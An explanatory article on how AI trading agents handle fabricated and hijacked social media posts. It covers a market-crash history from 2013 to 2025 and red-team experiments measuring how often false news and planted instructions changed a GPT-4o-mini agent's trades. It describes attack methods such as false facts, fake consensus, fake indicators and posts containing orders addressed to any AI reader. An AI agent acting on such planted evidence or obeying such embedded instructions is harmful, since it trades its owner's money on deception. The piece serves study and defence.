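# How AI agents respond to false and hijacked social media posts

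## How do AI agents use social media, and how does a false post reach them?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that reads information and takes actions with little or no human approval. Many agents read a feed, a stream of posts, headlines or search results. Some use it to trade shares, while others write reports, answer questions or raise alarms. Since almost anyone can open a social media account, a false statement can enter an agent's feed as easily as a true one, and the agent may act on it before any person has read it. Most experiments on how agents respond to false posts date from 2025 and 2026, and most used small or older models.

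### Agents that read feeds

Trading agents use prices, news and social media posts to generate buy and sell orders. Research agents search the web and write reports, often drawing on user-generated content, which is text that the public can add to a site, such as Reddit comments or Wikipedia edits. Chatbots with live search do the same job more quickly to answer a single question. Alert systems watch for posts about events such as fires or power cuts and notify someone.

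Agents use many of the same tools for these jobs. *SoMe*, by Xue, Cui and colleagues, presents a test platform with more than nine million posts, mainly from 32 social networks, and eight tools that language models can use to work with them. An agent looking for breaking events can search for posts by place and time, group similar ones and summarise each group. An agent answering a question about the same posts would use many of these tools too.

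Much of the research is about trading, partly because a mistake there loses money within seconds. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider social media the input most exposed to manipulation, because posts arrive in bulk with little vetting. They say dropping it is often unrealistic, however, since many share-trading strategies get much of their performance from social media signals.

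### Agents at retail brokers

In 2026 several brokers began letting AI agents access ordinary customers' accounts. The agents usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI programs to outside services.

Robinhood (2026) announced on May 27 that customers could connect their own agents to its trading platform, at first only to trade shares. An agent can trade only with money the customer puts into a separate account, but it can see the positions, balances and order history in all of the customer's accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Customers can let an agent trade without asking for confirmation, but they are then responsible for the result. Robinhood says it does not supervise, monitor or audit these outside agents. One of its sample requests is for an agent to look at news, "social sentiment" and recent prices and build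 the case for and against a stock, so Robinhood expects some agents to read social media.

Four months later, Robinhood began offering built-in agents, which need no technical set-up, to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026). Customers can choose whether to confirm each trade beforehand with these agents too. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents under the earlier scheme. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be around 200 for each of those accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as orders.

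Interactive Brokers started more cautiously. On June 1, Interactive Brokers (2026) let clients connect Anthropic's Claude to draft trades, which the client had to approve individually. On July 28, it extended access to a wide range of tools that support MCP. Its product page, *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, still stated that summer that "Instructions never become orders automatically". But on October 21, the company announced that eligible clients could authorise a connected AI to monitor more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds and submit trades by criteria the client sets. Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, confirms that clients do not have to approve each of these orders.

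Public.com, a smaller broker, offers both its own agents and, according to its documentation, an MCP server through which customers can connect a brokerage account to outside agents. Public promises that its own agents operate entirely on its platform, but an outside agent can read whatever its owner directs it to.

Other brokers give agents less access. Charles Schwab is blocking agents that try to log in to client accounts on clients' behalf, according to Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026). It is also running a small trial in which traders can connect one AI model, but the model may not move client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

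### One post, five steps

Suppose an unknown account falsely posts that a regulator has opened an investigation into Norvale, a fictional maker of industrial pumps. A trading agent that follows Norvale typically handles the post in five steps: collection, ranking, summary, decision and action. Each step can remove information that would help a reader judge the source.

Software fetches recent posts that mention the company and stores them. On the platform, a person could have seen how old the account was, what else it had posted and whether anyone had disputed the claim in the replies, but the stored record may leave out most of this. In the collection that Sua and colleagues released, which covers a year of posts about seven large technology companies, each record has four fields: the time, the text, the company's name and its ticker (the short symbol under which its shares trade). There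 is no field for the author. Xue and colleagues convert images and videos into captions and transcribed text, so a crude forgery of an official letter could reach the model as text, without the crooked logo that might have exposed it.

**Ranking.** There are usually more posts than the model can usefully read, so the software scores them and passes on only the top *k*, a fixed number. According to Sua and colleagues, these systems often favour posts that are eye-catching or strongly worded. An alarming claim about Norvale therefore scores well, while a dull denial from the company's press office may score too low to be passed on, leaving the model with no sign that anyone denied the claim.

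**Summary.** A model condenses the surviving posts into a short note. "An account with no history claims that Norvale is under investigation" can easily become "reports of a regulatory investigation at Norvale". If twenty accounts copied the original post, the note may mention multiple reports, which looks like corroboration from independent sources when there is only one source. In the trading systems that Sua and colleagues model, a separate "analyst" agent writes the note and sends it on as a message. The message's sender field names the analyst, so the account that started the rumour appears only if the analyst included it in the note.

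**Decision.** The agent uses the note, prices and other data to choose a position. In the framework of Sua and colleagues, a "coordinator" agent reduces all the analysts' notes to one number per asset. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a simpler design in which one call to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini returns "buy", "sell" or "hold", a number of shares and two price limits. Both designs lose any doubt about the source that isn't reflected in these outputs.

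**Action.** A risk check may compare the proposed trade with limits on borrowing or position size, and then the order to sell 200 Norvale shares goes to the market. The order is identical to one based on sound research. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. Here the two would match, because the customer asked the agent to sell on serious bad news and it did.

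All of these losses can be avoided. Xue and colleagues' tools include one that fetches a user's profile and another that searches a library of fact-checked reports. But these tools help only if the agent uses them before it decides, and a designer who cares about speed may leave them out.

### Four kinds of post

The Norvale rumour could have reached the agent from several kinds of account, and a check that catches one kind can miss another.

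In the case described so far, an unknown account posts a fabricated claim as fact. Nothing about the account makes the claim more credible, and an agent that kept a record of the author would have good reason to be wary.

Someone could open a spoofed account, with the regulator's name and emblem and a username one letter away from the real one. An agent that stores display names but drops usernames will attribute the account's posts to the regulator.

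A hijacked account is harder to spot. Someone takes over the regulator's real account and posts the same claim from it, much as intruders took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 and posted from it. The username, the followers and the years of earlier posts are all real, so confirming that the account belongs to the regulator doesn't expose the hijacking.

In the fourth case, a Norvale employee sees inspectors walk into the head office and posts about it in good faith. No independent source has supported the claim yet, so the post is unconfirmed and could be right or wrong. Much real news is unconfirmed in its first minutes. An agent that treats every unconfirmed post as a lie will miss this news, but accepting them all as fact will sooner or later lead it to trade on a rumour. The summary may reduce all four posts to the same line about an investigation at Norvale.

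### False evidence and false orders

Security researchers have for several years studied prompt injection, another way to mislead an agent through what it reads. An attacker plants text written as an instruction, such as a post with instructions for any AI that reads it to sell its Norvale shares. The attack works if the agent mistakes the text for an instruction from its owner.

The post about the invented investigation contains no command, so a defence that searches posts for hidden commands would not flag it. Wang and Saxena call this kind of attack information injection, in which the attacker plants false evidence and the agent errs while following its own rules. They describe those rules as a kind of contract under which the agent treats news as evidence and acts on it. A plausible false report satisfies that contract.

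Information injection also requires little access. In Wang and Saxena's model, the attacker needs only a public account. The attacker cannot see the agent's instructions, does not know which language model it runs on, has no access to the broker and cannot break into major news organisations. By contrast, an attacker who wants to corrupt a curated database that an agent consults must first gain write access to it. When Wang and Saxena tried both kinds of injection on their GPT-4o-mini agent, false evidence changed its trades far more often than false orders did.

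One post can both make a false claim and try to give the agent an order. It still helps to treat these as separate problems, because an agent that has learned to obey only its owner is no better at telling whether Norvale is under investigation.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the planted text achieves its defined effect. Wang and Saxena first record what the agent does with its ordinary feed. They then add the planted text, run the agent again, ten times in the main experiments, and count the runs in which the decision differs:

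attack success rate = runs with a changed decision ÷ all runs with the planted text

If the agent would have held its Norvale shares without the false post, but sells in six out of ten runs with it, the attack's success rate is 60%. That rate depends on what counts as a success. Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the number of shares, so buying 80 shares instead of 100 is a success even if the attacker wanted a sale. Another researcher might count only sales, and the two percentages would then measure different things, even for the same agent.

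Evaluating a defence also requires measuring its false-positive rate, the share of genuine items it wrongly blocks or discounts. In a hypothetical test, three versions of the Norvale agent each see 20 fabricated posts and 200 genuine ones.

| Version of the agent | Fabricated posts that change its decision | Attack success rate | Genuine posts blocked or ignored | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
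| No filter | 12 of 20 | 60% | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| With a filter | 3 of 20 | 15% | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Ignores every post | 0 of 20 | 0% | 200 of 200 | 100% |

Judged only by attack success rate, the last version is the best possible agent, because no post, true or false, can influence it. But it would also hold its shares through a genuine investigation, product recall or fraud for as long as the news was only on social media. Wang and Saxena therefore want researchers to report attack success at a fixed false-positive rate. Most filters have a threshold, and a designer can nearly always lower the attack success rate by blocking more of everything. Comparing two filters is fair only when both block the same share of real news.

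Even a modest false-positive rate can make a filter block more genuine posts than fabricated ones, because genuine posts are normally far more common. For example, a feed might carry 1,000 posts a day, 20 of them fabricated. If the filter in the table blocks 15 of those 20 and has a false-positive rate of 20%, it will also block 196 genuine posts, so about 93% of what it blocks is genuine.

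## Has a single false post moved automated systems before?

On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false claim that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within three minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Trading programs contributed to the fall, but no one has shown how many sold in response to the post and how many sold only because prices were falling.

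### The Associated Press hijacking

AP is one of the world's largest news agencies, and its account had nearly two million followers. The intrusion followed phishing attempts on AP's corporate network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Phishing messages trick people into giving away their passwords. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and the US Justice Department later charged two of its alleged members.

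The post appeared at 1:07:50 p.m. New York time, according to Fortune (2013). The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, stood at about 1,578. By 1:10 it had dropped as low as 1,563, according to *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). Oil fell too, while gold and US government bonds rose as investors looked for safety. Between 1:09 and 1:12, traders exchanged more than 620,000 E-mini contracts, the most popular futures on the S&P 500, according to *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (The Fiscal Times, 2013).

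At 1:11, the analytics firm Dataminr warned its clients that someone had probably hacked the AP account, citing a post by a reporter in the White House basement. *Hoax tweet tests firms that filter social media for Wall Street* (Vlastelica, 2013) reports that prices were already rising by then. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes of the false post, and the White House spokesman told reporters that the president was fine. Some traders had begun to doubt the story before they saw a denial, which may have helped prices start to recover.

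Reports differ on how long the account stayed online. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) says Twitter suspended it after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. Mediaite's *AP Gets Twitter Hacked, Reports Explosions At White House* says about five minutes and 2,500 retweets. Either way, the post was still up after the steepest part of the market's fall. The S&P 500 ended the day at 1,578.78, slightly above its level before the post.

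The $136 billion figure comes from multiplying the index's percentage fall by the total value of its companies. International Business Times puts these at 0.93% and about $14.6 trillion. Investors as a group didn't lose that much, because most sold nothing and their shares soon regained their value.

Those who sold near the bottom did lose money. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell shares automatically once the price falls to a set level. Suppose someone held shares worth $100 each and had an order to sell them at $99.20. A brief drop to $99 would trigger the sale, and a few minutes later the same shares would cost $100 again. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, thought that fast traders had probably profited both as prices fell and as they recovered. In *Meltdown Moments*, Chilton (2013) said that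 others had sold at a loss and then couldn't get back into the market.

### Who was selling?

Several traders took the speed of the fall as proof that programs had read the post and sold. Joe Fox, who founded an online broker, said in AP's own report on the crash, published in the Press Herald, that people could not have sold so fast.

Some programs did trade on news. Thomson Reuters sold a service that converted articles into code for them in less than a thousandth of a second. Irene Aldridge, a consultant on trading algorithms, told AP that most news-reading programs simply counted positive and negative words, without any filter. A post that combined "explosions", "White House" and "injured" would have scored as very negative. But the Thomson Reuters executive who described the service said it left Twitter out of its feeds because tweets contained too much noise and too little context.

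Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, stated as fact that a program searching for keywords had started the selling, but also reported that regulators had failed to identify the firm or firms responsible. The claim about the program seems to rest on what programmers and traders thought likely.

But the timing led Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, to conclude that people probably made the first trades and that programs then joined in. He found that the first high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second) didn't react until 15 seconds after the post. That is very slow for a program built to trade on a headline, but long enough for a person to read twelve words and sell.

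An adviser to the CFTC made a similar argument a week later, according to the transcript of the CFTC (2013) meeting. The adviser said the trades that moved the market came long enough after the post that they were hard to attribute to a program trading on tweets. Another adviser, Larry Tabb, said few firms traded on tweets yet, and he expected that the same report on a paid Dow Jones news feed would have caused a much more severe reaction.

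In 2015 a post leaked Twitter's disappointing results, and the company's shares plunged six seconds later. Analysts attributed the fall to high-frequency traders, according to an article on the LSE website. This is only a rough comparison with the AP post, because the leaked information was true and concerned a single company. A 15-second delay also doesn't rule out programs that read the AP post. A program might have waited to see how widely people shared it, or a data supplier might have delivered it late.

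The number of such programs is just as uncertain, and no one appears to have published a count. The head of RavenPack, a firm that sold news data to hedge funds, had heard from clients about "a few" high-frequency firms that fed raw Twitter data into their systems, but didn't know any of their names, according to Businessweek's *How Many HFT Firms Actually Use Twitter to Trade?* (2013). The data supplier Gnip said it sent the raw Twitter feed to more than a dozen large hedge funds. Those funds could have received the post, but that doesn't show whether they let a program trade on it.

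The evidence that programs reacted to prices is stronger. A falling price is enough to trigger a stop-loss order, even without news. High-frequency firms also withdrew their offers to buy, so each sale pushed prices down further. Manoj Narang, who ran the high-frequency firm Tradeworx, noticed a burst of market messages and told the firm's traders to send fewer orders. Hunsader estimated that 20% of trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds.

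The exchanges described a calmer market. Bryan Durkin of CME, which runs the exchange for E-mini futures, told the CFTC that there had been plenty of willing buyers and sellers throughout. The contract fell from 1,573 to 1,557 and returned to 1,573 within five minutes, without any sudden price gap between trades. Durkin had an interest in defending the exchange, and Hunsader was a prominent critic of high-speed trading. They may also have been looking at different markets, since futures trading can stay orderly while buyers of individual shares disappear.

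People responded to the false headline and the price moves in different ways. On CME's trading floor, customers who had seen the AP headline phoned brokers for confirmation. A trader at the New York Stock Exchange called a client who worked two blocks from the White House and could see it, and learned that nothing was happening there. A gold trader withdrew every bid and offer when the price began to move strangely. Rick Fier, a director of share trading, bought shares during the fall and said that "No human believed the story", but the calls for confirmation suggest that some people thought it might be true.

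On balance, Hunsader's sequence fits the evidence best. In his account, some people and perhaps some news-reading programs sold early, and then a larger wave of automatic selling and withdrawn offers followed. The evidence for the larger wave is stronger because firms described taking part in it, while no firm has publicly admitted that its program sold in response to the post.

Regulators had access to better data. In The Hill's *Markets watchdog*, Chilton said the CFTC was examining a five-minute period and 28 futures contracts. Miedema's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* reports that the commission's chairman, Gary Gensler, said the event had made it more urgent to publish a planned paper on automated trading. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) appeared that September, but its list of recent disruptions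 left out the AP crash and covered mainly faulty trading software and failures at exchanges.

In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford later studied the commentary on the crash. They argue that the speed of events and the secrecy of the algorithms make it hard to say what caused what.

### Systems that did not sell

Some automated systems read the same post but did not trade on it. According to Rogow, their owners had programmed them to compare a Twitter report with dozens of other signals, including reports from other verified sources and the location and clustering of related posts. When no other signal supported the AP post, automatic kill switches stopped the systems from trading.

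Checking who owned the account would not have helped, because it had been hijacked. Vlastelica notes that earlier hoaxes had mostly come from new accounts, which were easier to suspect. Gautam Dhingra, a hedge fund manager, said the market would not have crashed if the same post had come from Dhingra's account.

But the intruders controlled only some of AP's channels. The false report never appeared on the agency's news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013), so an agent could have compared the post with AP's other output before looking for support elsewhere. Emmett Kilduff, who ran the analytics firm Eagle Intel, also noticed oddities in the text, such as "Barack Obama" where AP would normally write "President Obama" or just "Obama". He said Eagle Intel would have clearly marked the post as a rumour when passing it to clients.

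That warning would have helped only clients who could act on it, such as a person who might hesitate over the word "rumour". A program that counts negative words may sell anyway. The systems that held back in 2013 did so because someone had decided in advance what they should do when a report was uncorroborated.

One of the CFTC's advisers thought the market had been lucky because only one source reported the explosions, and anyone watching several feeds could see that the others had not. The adviser thought the result would have been different if intruders had hijacked several news accounts and posted matching stories. A system that only counted reports might then have treated the false story as confirmed.

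Wang and Saxena use the AP case to explain why language-model agents could increase the danger. They argue that a supervised trading desk had three minutes to question the post in 2013, whereas an autonomous agent takes a position without human approval. This contrast is slightly overstated, because stop-loss orders and price-following programs also traded without approval in 2013. But language models can read almost any text, so many more kinds of false post can now influence a trade. Wang and Saxena also expect a hijacked news agency account to be more effective than the ordinary accounts in their tests.

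### Later incidents

In May 2023, Twitter accounts shared a fake image, apparently made with AI, of smoke rising beside what they said was the Pentagon. One of the accounts had a name that falsely suggested a link to Bloomberg News and a blue "verified" badge, which Twitter had by then begun to sell. The Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the claim. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% at most and recovered within minutes, mostly before the local fire department published a denial. Commentators blamed trading algorithms, but the algorithms' role is only presumed.

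**The SEC account hijacking, January 2024.** Someone gained control of the phone number linked to the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. At 4:11 p.m. on January 9, the intruder posted that the SEC had approved funds that hold bitcoin and trade on stock exchanges. Traders had expected the decision that week, and news outlets quickly repeated the claim. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to US prosecutors. SEC chair Gary Gensler announced the hijacking from his personal account at 4:26. Programs trade bitcoin around the clock, but no published evidence shows how many of them read the post.

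The SEC did approve the funds the next day. An agent that bought because of the false post and waited might have seen the claim come true, although the post gave it no good reason to believe the SEC had already decided.

On April 7, 2025, as share prices fell steeply, accounts on X posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. They attributed the claim to his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who had been asked about a pause on television that morning but hadn't confirmed one. An account called Walter Bloomberg, which has many followers but no connection with the news company, spread the claim widely. CNBC then showed it on air, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. None of these reports had an independent source.

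The S&P 500 jumped by several percent within minutes of the false report about a 90-day tariff pause. Within about half an hour, the White House had called the report fake news and the index had lost much of its gain. Here too, automated readers are only presumed to have played a part. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on many tariffs.

In August 2026, a Chinese regulator punished an individual investor for using AI tools to write false articles about a producer of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. The investor published them in November 2023, according to 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026). Four articles claimed that a boiler failure would stop production for at least six months, and 13 more claimed that an earthquake had damaged the factory. Together, the articles had fewer than 9,000 views by the day after publication. Some readers doubted the claims, and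 investors asked the company about them on an official stock exchange forum.

The investor traded soda ash futures while publishing the articles and made 85,000 yuan. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined the investor 400,000 yuan. The profit doesn't prove that the articles moved the price, and the report mentions neither a price change nor automated readers. The case does show that one person can use AI to produce many versions of a false claim.

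None of these incidents is a documented case of a language-model agent using its own funds to act on an unverified post. Graham, Chorazy and Harrington (2026) say in *The market moves before Trump posts* that trading systems read the president's posts within seconds and decide what to buy or sell a few seconds later. Programs would therefore probably read a false post from the same account, but we can't infer from this how they would respond.

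### Why famous cases are a poor guide

In all four market-wide incidents, from 2013 to 2025, the false claim would have mattered immediately if true, and the people spreading it relied on the credibility of a known institution or official. Prices moved back soon after traders doubted the claim or someone corrected it.

Prices don't always recover quickly, though. In 2008 an old article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced as if it were new, and the company's shares collapsed. Economists at the New York Fed (2011) used movements in the stock market, airline shares and oil prices to estimate what the shares would have been worth without the false news, and found that they were still below that estimate after three trading sessions. A false story about one company may do more lasting damage than one about the whole market, partly because fewer traders are ready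 to correct the price.

These cases are also famous because prices moved. AFP's *Hackers cause stir with 'Obama injured' AP tweet* (2013) reports that intruders posted false claims from the accounts of two CBS News programmes three days before the AP hijacking. The CBS posts appeared on a Saturday, when US stock exchanges were closed, and few people now remember them. A CFTC adviser who had spent 18 years at CME recalled that rumours of the president's assassination circulated a couple of times a year. Another said that people used multiple Twitter accounts every day to push claims about gold, silver and other markets.

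Smaller successes may also be missing from the record. The Fiscal Times mentions that in the months before the AP hijacking, anonymous users posing as well-known market figures pushed down the shares of particular companies. Perhaps nobody would investigate a false post that moved a little-traded share for a minute. We therefore cannot use the known incidents to estimate what proportion of false posts change an agent's decision. Measuring that requires experiments that count the posts an agent ignores as well as those it acts on.

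## How often does a fabricated post change what an agent does?

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena reported that fabricated news changed the decisions of a simple trading agent in 62% of runs, while planted instructions changed them in 14%. The rate varied widely with the company, the kind of event and what the agent had been about to do. A changed decision didn't always cost money, and some simulated accounts earned more with false news than without it. Planted instructions have worked far better against agents that can browse the web, send email or control machines than against this one.

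### A simple agent and 15 stocks

The agent is about 130 lines of Python around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each decision, the program sends the model a stock's recent prices, standard technical indicators, the news feed and the amount of cash available. The model's instructions are to trade in the direction of the price trend. The agent has no tools, so it cannot open a link, look up a company filing or search for a second report.

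Wang and Saxena chose a small model because news can lose its trading value within minutes or seconds, and larger models are slower and cost more per decision. They expect ordinary investors to make the same choice.

The 15 stocks ranged from Apple and Microsoft to smaller companies such as Lumentum, which makes optical components. With its ordinary feed, the agent planned to buy five of the stocks and to "hold", which here meant doing nothing, on the other ten. For a planted text *A*, a stock *t* and a trading mode *μ* (aggressive, medium or conservative), the formula for the attack success rate is:

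ASR(*A*, *t*, *μ*) = (1 ÷ *R*) × Σ 1[*d*ᵣ ≠ *d*₀], summed over runs *r* = 1 to *R*

Here *d*₀ is the agent's decision without the planted text, *d*ᵣ is its decision in run *r* with the text, and *R* is the number of runs, which was ten in the main benchmark. The bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match.

The 62% is the average of this rate over 3,750 runs, which covered 25 false claims and 15 stocks. The 14% comes from 3,000 runs, which covered 20 planted instructions and the same stocks. Several smaller experiments bring the total to about 10,000 decisions.

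Language models can give different answers to the same request, so some decisions might have changed by chance. To check, the researchers repeated the request 150 times without any planted text, and the decision never changed. In 95% of the runs where the planted text changed the decision, the agent switched to a different action, such as selling instead of holding. In the rest, it changed the size of its order by at least 67 shares.

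However, the main benchmark doesn't compare fabricated posts with harmless added text, so its rates measure the effect of the whole added block. It also doesn't compare them with true reports of the same events. If the chief executive of Norvale, the fictional pump maker, really had been arrested, cancelling a planned purchase would be sensible. The attack success rate shows how much a false claim influences the agent, but not whether the agent gives false claims more weight than true ones.

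### Five kinds of fabrication

Wang and Saxena wrote five versions of each of five kinds of false claim.

| Kind of fabrication | What a post about Norvale might contain | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | One specific event, such as an arrest | 79% |
| Fake indicators | Invented technical readings that favour buying | 65% |
| Fake agreement | Several supposed sources with the same conclusion | 62% |
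| Selective evidence | A few facts, presented as all the agent needs to consider | 53% |
| Sentiment | A claim that opinion has turned, with no specific event | 51% |

The most effective planted instructions, which were made to look like orders from someone with authority over the agent, succeeded in 23% of runs. Even the sentiment posts succeeded more than twice as often.

Two false claims changed the decision on every stock in every run: that a chief executive had been arrested, and that a finance chief had resigned over inflated revenue. The ten runs on each stock were very similar, so Wang and Saxena count this as 15 successes out of 15 rather than 150 out of 150. With so few independent cases, their 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 78% to 100%.

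The false claim still changed every decision when the researchers added up to 240 other headlines to the feeds for three stocks. They drew those headlines from a pool of only twelve, all about the wider economy, and none contradicted the claim. The test shows that a large amount of unrelated news doesn't stop a striking false report from changing decisions, but the researchers didn't include a denial from the company, which might have had a different effect.

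The agent usually disregarded posts about the wrong company. When the researchers put posts written about one company in another company's feed, only 7% changed the decision. Most of the exceptions involved related businesses, such as other technology companies and the chipmaker Nvidia.

### What the agent was about to do

False claims changed an average of 68% of decisions on the ten stocks the agent had planned to hold, and 48% on the five it had planned to buy. The difference was much larger for fake indicators, which changed the decision in 91% of runs when the agent had planned to hold and 12% when it had planned to buy.

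The 12% includes only attacks that changed the agent's decision, so it does not show that the agent had become more sceptical. The fake indicators favoured buying. Suppose the agent already plans to buy 100 Norvale shares, reads the fake indicators and buys 100 shares. The test counts this attack as a failure, even if the agent accepted every number in the post.

False facts showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 100% of the time when the agent was about to buy and 69% of the time when it was about to hold. Bad news gives an agent a reason to cancel a purchase, but an agent that owns no shares and already plans to do nothing can respond to the same news without changing its plan.

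The same problem affects a test in which the agent already owned the stock. None of the false claims changed its decision, but it had been about to sell its shares anyway, so Wang and Saxena don't treat the 0% rate as evidence of resistance. We can learn little from their results about an agent that owns Norvale shares and intends to keep them.

The planned action explains only part of the variation between companies. The agent had planned to hold both Microsoft and Amazon, yet false claims changed 34% of its decisions on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon. Each stock had only one planned action on the day of the test, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the planned action from the effects of industry, company size or the model's prior knowledge of the company.

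False posts succeeded less often when the agent was told to trade only with high confidence. In a smaller test on five stocks, their average success rate fell from 70% in aggressive mode to 28% in this conservative mode. In conservative mode, the rate was 0% for the three stocks the agent had planned to hold and 70% for the two it had planned to buy. The conservative instructions stopped false posts from starting new trades but didn't protect the trades the agent already intended to make.

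### Which events work best

In a separate experiment, Wang and Saxena wrote false reports of 22 kinds of event and tested each three times on all 15 stocks. Reports about regulation and legal matters changed 67% of decisions, and reports about company leadership, insider share purchases and short sellers (traders who bet that a share price will fall) changed 64%. The rate was 58% for corporate actions such as mergers, 54% for unusual activity in the options market, 49% for economic data, and 46% for earnings and analysts' opinions. Pure narrative, such as a claim that traders were losing faith in a company, changed the fewest decisions, at 26%.

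The researchers suggest that the model gives most weight to events with a clear yes-or-no outcome, especially when a regulator or auditor decides it. But the effect varied widely within categories. Among the regulatory reports, a rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an SEC investigation, the closest match to the Norvale rumour, changed only 29%. The narrative category had only two reports, so its average depends heavily on how the researchers wrote them.

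False good news also changed more decisions than false bad news whenever the researchers tested both versions of an event. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, against 22% for weak earnings. A friendly merger rumour changed 78%, against 40% for a report that the government would block a merger. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the fact that the agent usually owned nothing and planned to do nothing at the start. Three of the four reports about earnings and analysts were bad news, which may partly explain that category's low average.

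When a false report changed a decision, it usually pushed the agent in the intended direction. Of 543 changed decisions, 474 were purchases after good news or sales after bad news. In another 60, bad news led the agent to cancel a planned purchase. The other nine went the opposite way.

### Do larger models resist?

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, running each attack three times for each of five stocks.

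| Model | False facts | Sentiment | Fake indicators | Fake agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Two of the five attacks were false facts, so they count twice in the average.

The fake indicators and the fake agreement had no effect on GPT-4o. The researchers think this is because both contradicted the real market data in the same request. A report that a chief executive had been arrested didn't contradict any price or indicator, so the model had nothing to check it against.

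GPT-5 had almost the same average as GPT-4o but different weaknesses. It acted on false facts less than half as often as GPT-4o, but the fake indicators changed 60% of its decisions. As with the smaller model, the effect of the false facts depended on its original position. They changed between 33% and 100% of decisions on the three stocks where GPT-5 had already bet on a rise, and none on the two it had planned to leave alone.

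Most of the columns come from only 15 runs, and some of GPT-5's changes may have been random. The researchers could not adjust its temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and they reported their check for chance changes only for GPT-4o-mini.

The GPT-5 test also made the false posts unusually easy to recognise. The researchers placed each one at the end of the feed under a label identifying it as adversarial, which a real attacker would not add. In another experiment, they compared flagged posts with the same posts "blended" into the feed, where each appeared first and looked like an ordinary headline.

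| Model | Flagged | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have seemed immune if the researchers had tested only flagged posts. The flag probably served as a warning, but the researchers also changed the post's position, so the flag may not explain the whole difference. The 46% rate is not an estimate of how often Claude would act on a typical false post, because the researchers chose 12 event reports for this experiment that had worked especially well against GPT-4o-mini.

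There is no blended result for GPT-5, so its 45% with flagged posts could be close to the real figure, as the flagged result would be for GPT-4.1-mini, or far too low, as it was for Claude. The main benchmark also used flagged posts, so its 62% for GPT-4o-mini may understate how often unmarked fabrications would change that model's decisions.

### What happened to the money

Wang and Saxena also let the GPT-4o-mini agent trade six of the stocks, one at a time, using two months of past prices. Each simulated account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000.

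One false post made little difference to the final balance. On average, accounts ended $30 higher after one post of false good news and $125 higher after one post of false bad news. The researchers attributed these differences to ordinary market movements.

They then kept adding false posts throughout the two months. Each piece of false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares, or roughly 80% of its buying power. The percentage is more useful for comparison because the dollar figure depends on the account's size. Someone who knew these purchases were coming could try to profit by buying first, but would need money and a brokerage account.

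The accounts that received false good news ended the two months $1,309 richer, on average, than the same accounts without it. Prices mostly drifted upward during that time, and the false posts kept the agent invested when it might otherwise have stayed out. Much of the average came from a $4,904 gain in the account for Micron, a memory-chip maker. The median gain was $746, and the Apple account ended $698 worse off than it would have without the posts.

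The extra profit came with more risk. The largest fall from an account's peak value grew by 7.9 percentage points on average, and by almost 17 points for Microsoft. The same purchases would have lost money in a falling market.

False bad news had the opposite effect on returns. It pushed the agent out of rising stocks and left the accounts $309 worse off on average. The Alphabet, Micron and Devon Energy accounts were each $670 to $799 worse off. The simulation used fixed historical prices, so it leaves out any effect the agent's orders would have on the market.

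### Other tests of trading agents

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that false news could change trades without hurting returns much. The experiment simulated an agent that traded Bitcoin on 60 days in March and April 2023. A program made small changes to real news, such as altering a figure or giving a different cause for a price move. It recorded which changes had affected the agent's decisions and used those more often.

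This attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%), but its return fell only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three other methods of generating false news changed between 9 and 13 decisions, and all of them raised the return, in one case to 52.73%. Bitcoin's price can move sharply in a day, so changing a few trades can greatly raise or lower the return.

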